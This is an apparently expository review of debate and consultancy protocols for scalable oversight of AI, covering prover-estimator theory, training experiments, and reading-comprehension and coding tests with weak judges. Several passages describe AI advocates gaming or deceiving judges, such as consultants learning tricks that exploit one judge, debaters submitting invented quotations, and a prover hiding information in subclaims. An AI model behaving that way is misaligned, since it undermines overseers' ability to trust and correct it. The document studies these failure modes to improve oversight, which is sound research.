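In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which again breaks claims into subclaims but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim down, and Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.

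1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities decides what the subclaims imply about the original claim, and Alice gains or loses depending on whether she was right about the direction of Bob's error.
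4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats on that. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Her reward in a round is

ρ^(−k) × A × (outcome − p),

where p is Bob's probability, the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false, and A is −1 if she called p too high, +1 if too low and 0 if about right. The number k counts the rounds still to come, and ρ is a measure of stability. Because ρ is normally above 1, later rounds are worth more. Bob's reward is the negative of hers, apart from a small opening payment to Alice that depends on whether her answer agrees with a draw from Bob's first probability.

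In the dispute over the 600-digit number, Bob knows that Alice's claim is false but not where the flaw is. He can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This fits his view that the number is composite and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks a subclaim and says 90% is too high, and the judge can then check it. One time in ten the subclaim is false and she gains 0.9. Nine times in ten it is true and she loses 0.1. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she had said 90% was too low. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is, and an obfuscated argument is designed so that she doesn't.

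Some honest arguments fail under this protocol too. Bob could falsely give the same 90% to ten true subclaims and conclude that the main claim is false, though he would be only slightly wrong about each subclaim. To protect honest provers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε. A chain of ten steps that all have to be true has ρ = 10, because a single error in a random place gives each step a 1/10 chance of being wrong but always changes the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that a majority do has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. The protocol therefore suits conclusions drawn from many independent pieces of evidence better than mathematical proofs, and the researchers suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a program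 that checks proofs.

They prove that an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, where d is the number of levels. They also prove that for any Alice, some Bob with a limited multiple of her computing power can hold her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The second result doesn't need stability, so an honest Alice may lose her reward if her argument is unstable, but instability won't help a dishonest one. The researchers corrected the main theorem in a version dated July 2026 because the original definition of stability was faulty.

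The numbers in these results matter for training. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists. It constructs him with a learning procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure.

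### A first attempt at training

In the AAAI symposium paper *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to find such a Bob by ordinary training. They trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, as prover and estimator on questions from QuALITY. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged by majority vote whether subclaims were true. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates using its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave and the verdict. This gave the estimator more help than the protocol gives Bob, who gets outside judgements only in the last round. They updated the prover every fifth batch by GRPO, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

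Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% although it had access to the story. A run with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days for 120 rounds and did no better.

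Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't carry over to models trained by gradient descent, and that the failure is structural, not just a matter of scale. Their evidence is too weak to support this. The prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, so the experiment shows that it failed to learn but gives little evidence about where the incentives would have led. They also list small models, shallow debates and a noisy judge among their limitations, and they had no test for obfuscated arguments. They report neither accuracy on new questions nor results for the two baselines they describe. Still, the theorem assumes an estimator with reliable probabilities, and their runs didn't produce one even with direct supervision. They propose training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training the prover against it.

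### Interactive proofs with one advocate

Other researchers have gone back to a single advocate. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-advocate protocol can cover every computation that consults human judgement. For example, if the result depends on all of a thousand judgements, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore look at robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small share of the judgements change.

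The advocate lists the judgements it relied on, and the verifier checks a random sample. If the result still holds when 1% of the judgements are wrong, a cheating advocate has to falsify more than 1%, and 300 random checks would miss every false one less than 5% of the time. The verifier also has to confirm, by more conventional interactive proofs, that the advocate asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the advocate must first send a kind of fingerprint of its list, so that it can't change the list to suit the checks. This robustness to errors is similar to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. Chen and colleagues argue that it is a natural requirement, because a conclusion that depends on every fallible human judgement being right isn't very useful.

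In these proofs the verifier is an algorithm that occasionally asks people for judgements. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the verifier is a person who may make mistakes. This is closer to consultancy, except that only checks the person has carried out count as evidence, not the model's arguments alone. One failed check ends the review.

A check can catch a wrong claim under two conditions. There must be a known limit, q, on how often a false claim would pass the check if the person carried it out correctly, whatever the model says. And the person must carry it out correctly with at least a known probability, c. A false claim then passes with probability at most

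1 − c(1 − q).

The person multiplies these limits together after each pass and accepts the claim when the product falls to a chosen level, such as 5%. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most 5%, even if the model adapts its answers to the questions.

Suppose the task is to check a product of two large matrices. Freivalds' test multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. If the person carries out each test correctly 99% of the time, a wrong product passes five tests at most 3.3% of the time. If the model also answers adequately 99% of the time, a correct product passes all five at least 90.4% of the time. Each additional test lowers the chance of accepting a wrong product, but also lowers the guaranteed rate of accepting a correct one.

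Other tasks are less favourable. The paper's running example is a conference schedule that the model claims has no conflicts. The organizer picks requirements at random and checks them against the records. With twenty requirements and one conflict, each check misses the conflict 95% of the time, so the organizer needs 59 random checks that find no conflict to reach the 5% level. Checking all twenty requirements once would be quicker and would give a certain answer. The limit q must come from the structure of the task, and for many questions, such as whether a historian's interpretation is fair, nobody knows how to find one.

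The researchers tested a version of this procedure only with language models in both roles, on GPQA and on Humanity's Last Exam, another set of very difficult questions. The answers the verifier model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations can't be used to estimate c.

### What a safety case needs from the reward

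A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) outlines one that combines theory and experiment. Guan and Hou summarise the proposal as fine-tuning a pre-trained language model through a debate process that meets the theory's requirements. The training signal then has to reward honest answers more than dishonest ones, by a wide enough margin for the model to learn from, and developers need a way to check that it does.

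The 2025 theorems provide one such test. If Alice's average reward reaches what an honest prover with stable arguments would earn, she is answering nearly all questions correctly, and if it stays below that level, training has failed. But the test works only when Bob is as strong as the theorem requires. A dishonest Alice could earn a high reward against a weak estimator like the one in Guan and Hou's runs, so developers would need separate evidence that Bob's probabilities are good, which the theorems don't provide.

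The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so Alice may be wrong on a small share of them, possibly including those where an error does the most harm. A safety case would have to show either that the intended use can tolerate a few wrong answers or that something else would catch them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues name two further gaps. Human judgement decides the last round, so if people consistently make the same mistake, training will reinforce that mistake in the model. Alice could also use her freedom in choosing subclaims to hide information in them. The reward wouldn't penalise this, because it depends on whether the subclaims are true and how well Bob estimates them.

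## Reading tests in which the judge cannot see the text

The theory of debate assumes ideal debaters and a judge who decides the last step correctly. To test real debaters and judges, researchers need questions that have known answers but that the judge can't settle alone. Between 2022 and 2024, several studies used reading comprehension questions for this purpose. The advocates read a long story, and the judge answered a question about it using only what the advocates revealed.

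These studies used models that have long since been replaced, among them GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The comparisons between protocols may hold up better, because each study tested its protocols on the same kind of question.

### How the test works

The questions come from QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a multiple-choice dataset. Most of the studies used its out-of-copyright science fiction stories, which are roughly 5,000 words long. Each question has four options. The experimenters keep the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers found most tempting, and assign one to each side.

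They also select difficult questions. The stricter versions use only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and most readers with only 45 seconds answered wrongly, so the answer is in the story but takes time to find. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge seldom helps. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, judges started with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer 91% of the time.

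Advocates may quote the story, and software checks each quotation against the text. Khan and colleagues showed the judge exact matches marked as verified and all other quotations marked as unverified. The judge could trust that a verified quotation came from the story, but not that the advocate had interpreted it correctly. Without this check, an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a plot to support it. When Khan and colleagues removed quotations, judge accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy.

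Hiding the text from the judge gives the advocate an advantage even when the same model plays both roles. But this is only one kind of advantage. A future system might reason better than its overseer, or know things that it can't quote from any document. The tests also measure only judge accuracy, because the experimenter decides which answer each advocate defends.

### Two results that found no benefit

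In Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues' *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), both the advocates and the judges were people. Experienced writers argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters and attached one to three excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to answer each question and could search the whole story. They were given the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments.

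The crowdworkers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy. One possible reason is that some crowdworkers mistrusted the arguments, as about a quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they did. Another is that each writer had argued without answering the other side.

A few months later, the same group tested that explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hiring professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. In one story, a machine carries human captives through space, and the question is what the alien ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The advocate for the wrong answer quoted real lines about the masters and argued that wanting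 captives alive is typical of bounty hunters. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that something is missing from a story, so a judge who hasn't read it has to notice that the first advocate never quotes a line about bounty hunters.

These judges, however, could read the story. They were the best 16 of 32 candidates and had up to five minutes for each judgement. They judged each question twice, the second time with the rebuttals.

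| What judges saw besides the story | First judgement | Second judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Excerpts and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |

The figures are the percentages of questions that judges answered correctly. Judges abstained on about 7% or 8% of questions. The researchers then changed the scoring so that abstaining was the best choice for judges who were less than 75% sure. Judges gave fewer correct answers, but the arguments still made no significant difference. Poor writing probably doesn't explain this, since two raters gave a sample of the arguments an average score above 7 out of 10.

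The null results apply to readers who already have the most useful excerpts and can look up their context. For them, an argument takes up time and adds little. The researchers had to withhold the story to find out whether debate helps someone who depends on the advocates.

### Human debaters before a judge without the story

Michael and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2023, and they also let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The judges were always people, but the arguments came from people in some sessions and GPT-4 in others.

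| Advocates | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When the advocates were human, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the debate transcripts were about a third shorter. Some questions had doubtful answers, so the researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

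Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, and only human debate scored higher. In every condition, judges were overconfident when they were more than 90% sure, and the rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

The ten-point difference has a p-value of 0.04, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the protocols were equally good. The calculation treats every session as independent, although many shared a story or a participant. Consultancy also began in June, four months after the debates, so the participants and their experience differed between conditions.

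Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the advocate. GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much lower at responding to its opponent. It was also bad at lying, which made its consultancies easier to judge than people's.

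Judges were more accurate with skilled human advocates than with GPT-4 in debate (84% versus 78%) and less accurate in consultancy (74% versus 80%). This suggests that debate gets better as advocates improve, while consultancy gets worse. But the comparison covers only two kinds of advocate, which differ in much more than skill, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The wrong verdicts offer some support for the same idea. In 46% of the human debates that ended in one, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a stronger debater should do less often. The judge was also at fault in some of these debates. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates came after a single round, before either debater could rebut the other.

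### More persuasive debaters and more persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, whose persuasiveness they could adjust, so that they could compare advocates over a range of skill. A debate lasted three rounds, and in each round the two debaters wrote at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. Both protocols were limited to 900 words in total, because model judges tended to prefer longer arguments whatever their quality. The advocates in the main comparison were copies of GPT-4 Turbo.

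| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

A GPT-4 Turbo judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The researchers selected these judges by their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using the answer key. The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it isn't an exact baseline for the other two figures. Letting people question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy.

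#### Measuring persuasiveness without the answers

The researchers' central finding came from a tournament between 20 debaters built from four models. They made some debaters more persuasive by best-of-N sampling, in which the model drafts N arguments and submits the one that a stand-in for the judge rates most convincing. This is an easy substitute for training the model on the judge's approval.

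Debaters met different opponents on 291 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Each pair debated each question twice, swapping sides, so that nobody gained from having the easier answer. The researchers turned the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The rating depends only on the judge's approval, so nobody needs to know which answers are correct to calculate it.

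They then used the answer key to give every debater two further ratings, one for defending correct answers (E_C) and one for defending incorrect answers (E_I). Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater also argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge chose the correct answer more often when the debater had a higher rating.

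The two ratings explain why. When a debater faces its own copy, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, which happens with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400)).

If extra skill raised a debater's ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers equally, judge accuracy would not change. If the advantage from defending the correct answer grows from 50 points to 200, accuracy rises from 57% to 76%. Optimizing debaters for approval therefore helps the judge only if it improves arguments for correct answers more than arguments for incorrect ones, as it did in this experiment.

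Better evidence is one likely reason. Within each family of models, the more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations, while the less persuasive ones more often submitted invented quotations, which the software did not verify. The text usually contains better passages to support the correct answer. The opponent also makes a false argument less effective, because the judge sees a misleading quotation alongside the passage that contradicts it.

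#### Why consultants went the other way

Judge accuracy fell as consultants, who have no opponent to rebut them, became more persuasive. Best-of-N sampling increased the judge's acceptance of incorrect advocacy faster than its acceptance of correct advocacy. The researchers suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for the truth and badly for falsehoods, so their false arguments have more room to improve.

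The consultancy result is partly due to a judge that was easily persuaded. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Because half the consultants defended wrong answers, that much agreement limits accuracy to 60%, close to the measured 54%. A more sceptical judge would have done better, and the 22-point gap between debate and consultancy would probably have been smaller. The gap was ten points for the human judges in the same study, who were harder to convince.

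Results with human judges partly supported the finding about debate too. When Khan and colleagues gave them debates by two lower-rated models, the judges were less accurate than with GPT-4 debaters. But their accuracy was similar for the two weaker models, whose ratings were 139 points apart, so ratings from a model judge don't closely predict how accurate human judges will be.

A debater's rating depended most on which model it was, and less on how many drafts it sampled. A better model also understands the story better, so the rise in judge accuracy can't be due to persuasion alone. Arnesen and colleagues are also unsure whether the trend continues among the strongest, GPT-4-level debaters. The safest reading is that, with these models and stories, seeking the judge's approval made consultancy less truthful but not debate.

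### The first debaters trained on verdicts

Choosing among drafts does not change the model itself, but reinforcement learning does. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used it to train versions of Claude 2, Anthropic's model, as debaters. Earlier Anthropic models had struggled to engage with opponents over several rounds, so each debater wrote only one argument and never saw the other's.

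Training used self-play, with one model arguing both sides. Its reward for each argument was the judge's score for the answer it defended minus the score for the other answer, so one side gained what the other lost. Meanwhile, the judge learned from the answer key to give the correct verdict after reading both arguments.

The debaters became more persuasive, and after 50 steps the judge's accuracy on 500 questions held out from training had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the answers stayed at about 67%. But Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between a debater's strength and the judge's accuracy, though he suspected that more capable models would show a stronger one. The judge was tested with the same range of debaters at each stage, so its gain came from being trained with ground truth, which would not be available in the same way in a real oversight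 problem.

Arnesen and colleagues instead froze the judge and trained only the debaters. Their debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 adapted to read long texts. They trained it first on existing debate transcripts, then for two rounds with a modified form of DPO.

To generate preference pairs, the researchers had the debater write two versions of its speech at each turn and continued the debate separately from each, so a two-turn debate produced four transcripts. They scored each speech by the judge's final confidence in the side it defended, averaged over the transcripts that contained it. Both speeches in a pair defended the same answer, so training taught the model how to argue rather than which answer to choose.

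Ordinary DPO records only which speech did better. The researchers also used the size of the difference. If C₁ and C₂ are the judge's confidence after each speech, their target for how strongly the model should prefer the first was

σ(γ(C₁ − C₂)),

where σ is the same curve as in ordinary DPO and γ was 7 for debate. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the target is 80%. With 0.62 and 0.60 it is only 53%, though ordinary DPO would treat both pairs alike. This needs a judge whose confidence means something. GPT-4 Turbo had mostly reported extreme confidence, which was another reason for fine-tuning it.

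The starting debater won 31% of its debates against the other versions saved during training, and the fully trained one won 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points on 433 questions, although the debaters were trained only on the judge's confidence, not on the answer key. Accuracy improved both on questions where the starting model would have chosen to defend the correct answer and on those where it would have chosen the wrong one.

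The consultant also became more persuasive with training, as the judge went from accepting its answer 36% of the time to about half the time, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. The researchers compared debate with three forms of consultancy, all using the same trained consultant.

| Protocol | Average judge accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Debate | 77% |
| Double consultancy, with both cases in one transcript | 75% |
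| Ensembled consultancy, with separate verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Single consultancy | 68% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points but double consultancy by only two, so most of its advantage over single consultancy came from the judge hearing a case for each answer.

By the end of training, the debater was quoting almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while the consultant was quoting 70% fewer, although that figure varied a lot. Almost all (98%) of what the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers also tested both advocates with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was 0.51. The consultant had apparently learned tricks that worked on one particular judge, which is a form of judge exploitation.

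### Is the judge just receiving evidence?

In these tests the judge can't see the story, so debate might help only because two opposed advocates reveal more of the useful passages than one does. If so, the results would apply to tasks in which the judge is missing documents, but not to tasks in which the judge has all the documents and can't follow the reasoning. They would also do little to support Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because that claim is about refutation.

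Several of the findings support this objection. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, excerpts helped judges but arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues found that a GPT-4 Turbo judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, because free text gave the advocate for the wrong answer more ways to mislead. Of the 16 human judges who filled in their feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In two thirds of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen its evidence poorly.

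Letting debaters answer each other seems to have mattered little. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after one turn, when neither debater could answer the other, as after two. Khan and colleagues found that adding rounds did not improve GPT-4 Turbo's performance as a judge, and weaker model judges got worse.

Michael and colleagues' human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and their consultancies 5.8%, yet judges were more accurate after debates. The advantage therefore can't come simply from showing the judge more text. The researchers suggest that a claim is more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, so a debater needs fewer quotations to support it. They did not test this directly, and the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that two opposed advocates choose more useful passages. A lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer can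 fill its quota with true but irrelevant quotations.

On that account, debate would still be valuable. An overseer can't read all of a company's records or an entire scientific literature, and would need somebody to pick out what matters, including what a dishonest advocate would prefer to hide. Judges needed only a small share of the story, which Michael and colleagues regard as promising for such cases. But debate depends on evidence the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that other fields need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics, and that some of a model's knowledge may be impossible to cite or to verify with any tool.

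When each side speaks only once, a debate and a double consultancy look identical to the judge, so any difference must come from how the advocates were trained. Arnesen and colleagues found that the judge was more accurate with models trained by debate throughout the second half of training, although the difference was not significant at the last checkpoint. Debate can therefore improve the training signal even when nobody refutes anything. They argue that empty assertions and repetition earn less reward when the judge can compare them with a better-supported case. However, the debaters learned partly to quote more, so the benefit may not carry over to tasks where there is nothing to quote.

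The most direct test is to use questions with no hidden text, as Khan and colleagues had already done. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten sets of questions, debate was less accurate than simpler methods on all but one, a test of common misconceptions. When Claude 2 judged GPT-4 debaters, it did no better than when it answered alone. The researchers attributed these results to the models rather than to debate itself. A judge that already knows the subject can ignore the debate, and Claude 2 may have been too weak to weigh the arguments. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively. Kenton and colleagues, who tested a wider range of tasks in 2024, also found debate's advantage clearest on reading comprehension.

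## Tasks in which the judge sees the whole problem

The judge in a hidden-text task lacks information, but a lack of skill is more likely in the cases that matter most for oversight. A person may see every line of a program and still not be able to tell whether it works. Kenton and colleagues therefore designed most of the tasks in their 2024 study to test a gap in skill.

The benefit of arguments is also harder to show on these tasks, because the judge can try to solve the problem alone, and the arguments are useful only if they improve on that attempt. In reading-comprehension tasks where the judge can't see the story, it can do little better than guess without arguments, so a few honest quotations help a lot.

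### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets were hidden-text tasks, including QuALITY. Five were closed tasks, in which the judge and the advocates saw only the question. These covered grade-school mathematics, formal logic, truthfulness, college-level knowledge and difficult science (GPQA). The ninth set had questions with images. Each question had two answer choices, the correct one and a wrong one picked at random. The advocates were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three others, most of them weaker.

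Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. The researchers gave this little weight, because a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is an easy baseline to beat. They cared more about whether judges were more accurate with debate than when answering alone. On the hidden-text tasks, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but every judge did best when it could read the text. On the closed tasks, the result depended on the judge.

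| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was as capable as the models it judged. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 come closest to a weak overseer of a strong model, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. There was no significant difference on the image questions either.

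One round of argument worked as well as three, and it made no significant difference whether the debaters spoke at the same time or in turn. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict had no effect or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then disregarded better reasoning from the advocates. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate on the hidden-text tasks, as Khan and colleagues had found, but there was no clear trend on the closed tasks. The researchers suspect that their judges had been trained far more on answering questions than on judging debates, and that some training in judging would help.

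Another team repeated the comparison on a small scale and got similar results. They generated wrong answers, with worked solutions, to 100 grade-school word problems and had seven models argue in one-round debates before four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and not consistently better than having the judge answer alone. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Judges also seemed to prefer models like themselves. Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger Llama 2 debater, and GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with a copy of itself.

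### When the advocate picks the answer

A model in training proposes its own answers, so Kenton and colleagues also studied open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it would have given if asked directly, and its opponent must defend the other. As with open consultancy, they reused existing sessions, treating the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's own as the protagonist. The model's own answer was right on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions.

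Judges did slightly better with open consultancy than with open debate when the advocate had picked the right answer, since a consultant has no opponent arguing against that answer, but they did much worse with consultancy when the advocate had picked the wrong one. Overall, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods on the closed and image tasks, while weaker judges were less accurate with open debate. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

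Two protocols can give the judge similar overall accuracy but produce very different training signals. Suppose the advocate is right on 84% of questions. With invented acceptance rates, a judge that accepts 90% of an open consultant's right answers and 85% of its wrong ones is right 78% of the time. If the same judge accepts 85% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones in open debate, it is right 79% of the time. But the advocate's incentive to pick the right answer, a − b, is 0.05 in consultancy and 0.30 in debate. A model trained on the consultancy verdicts would have little reason to correct its mistakes.

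### A critic that is free to agree

In open debate, the opponent must object even to an answer it believes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal (May 2026), removes that requirement. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree. They then write two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and neither may change its position. The judge sees the problem and the solution throughout and decides whether the solution is correct.

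The baseline is open consultancy on the same solution, so the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The researchers also tested each protocol without the later speeches. In the shortened consultancy, the judge reads only the solution, like an ordinary AI judge in RLAIF. In the shortened debate, the judge also reads the critic's opening verdict.

The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce exactly the correct output grid. The same model played proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge.

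Because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything, the researchers used macro-F1, which serves the same purpose as the Matthews correlation coefficient in the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues. The judge gets one score for how it handles correct solutions and another for incorrect ones. For correct solutions,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of approved solutions that are correct, and R (recall) is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. For incorrect solutions, P is the share of rejected solutions that are incorrect, and R is the share of incorrect solutions that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

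Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge approves 72 of the correct ones and 12 of the incorrect ones. Its F1 is 0.88 on correct solutions and 0.44 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.66. A judge that approved all 100 would also be 80% accurate, but its F1 scores would be 0.89 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.44.

| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solves the task alone (proposer / judge) | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking (consultancy / debate) |
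|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two, where the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than three to five points.

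### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to what the critic can offer and whether the judge uses it. To help, the critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that has read only the solution. It was better in the three pairings that gained. It was 0.7 points better in the small Qwen pairing and slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing.

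A model's advantage at checking solutions over writing them did not predict whether its critiques would help the judge. Every model had this advantage, solving 60% to 74% of problems but assessing 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. The gpt-oss critic's judge was already as good at checking as the critic, so the critiques did not help.

The judge also has to test the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The researchers reviewed samples of the judges' written verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate, where it tended to summarize the critic's opinion. The judges that gained from debate kept doing their own checking.

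The evidence doesn't show whether both conditions are necessary, because the two pairings that showed no gain met neither. Elasky and colleagues call their diagnosis a hypothesis supported by five pairings. They also note that the puzzles were much harder than the code, so they could not fully separate the critic's lead over the judge from general differences in capability.

There is some doubt about how much the checking contributed. In the pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own, which is the score a judge would get by copying the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a blog post about the same project that was rewritten in June, reports that in the larger Qwen pairing the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that gap is expected, since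 critics make more mistakes on hard problems. But the researchers concluded that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping", even though its prompt told it to verify the solution for itself.

On that reading, the judge was mostly repeating the critic's verdict. This works as long as the critic is trying to be right, as it was here, but a critic trained to win the judge's approval could exploit a judge that copies it.

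### False approvals and false rejections

Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that gained, the judge approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often under debate than under consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. On a puzzle, the critic might point to a grid that doesn't fit the proposer's rule, and on code it might give an input that breaks the program.

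Elasky and colleagues regard false approvals as more harmful in training than false rejections. Approving a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, and each approval makes it more likely to produce the same kind of flawed solution again. Rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward, which the model can still earn with another correct solution, so scattered false rejections mainly slow its learning. Consistent false rejections could do more damage, because a judge that always rejected a valid method would teach the model to avoid it.

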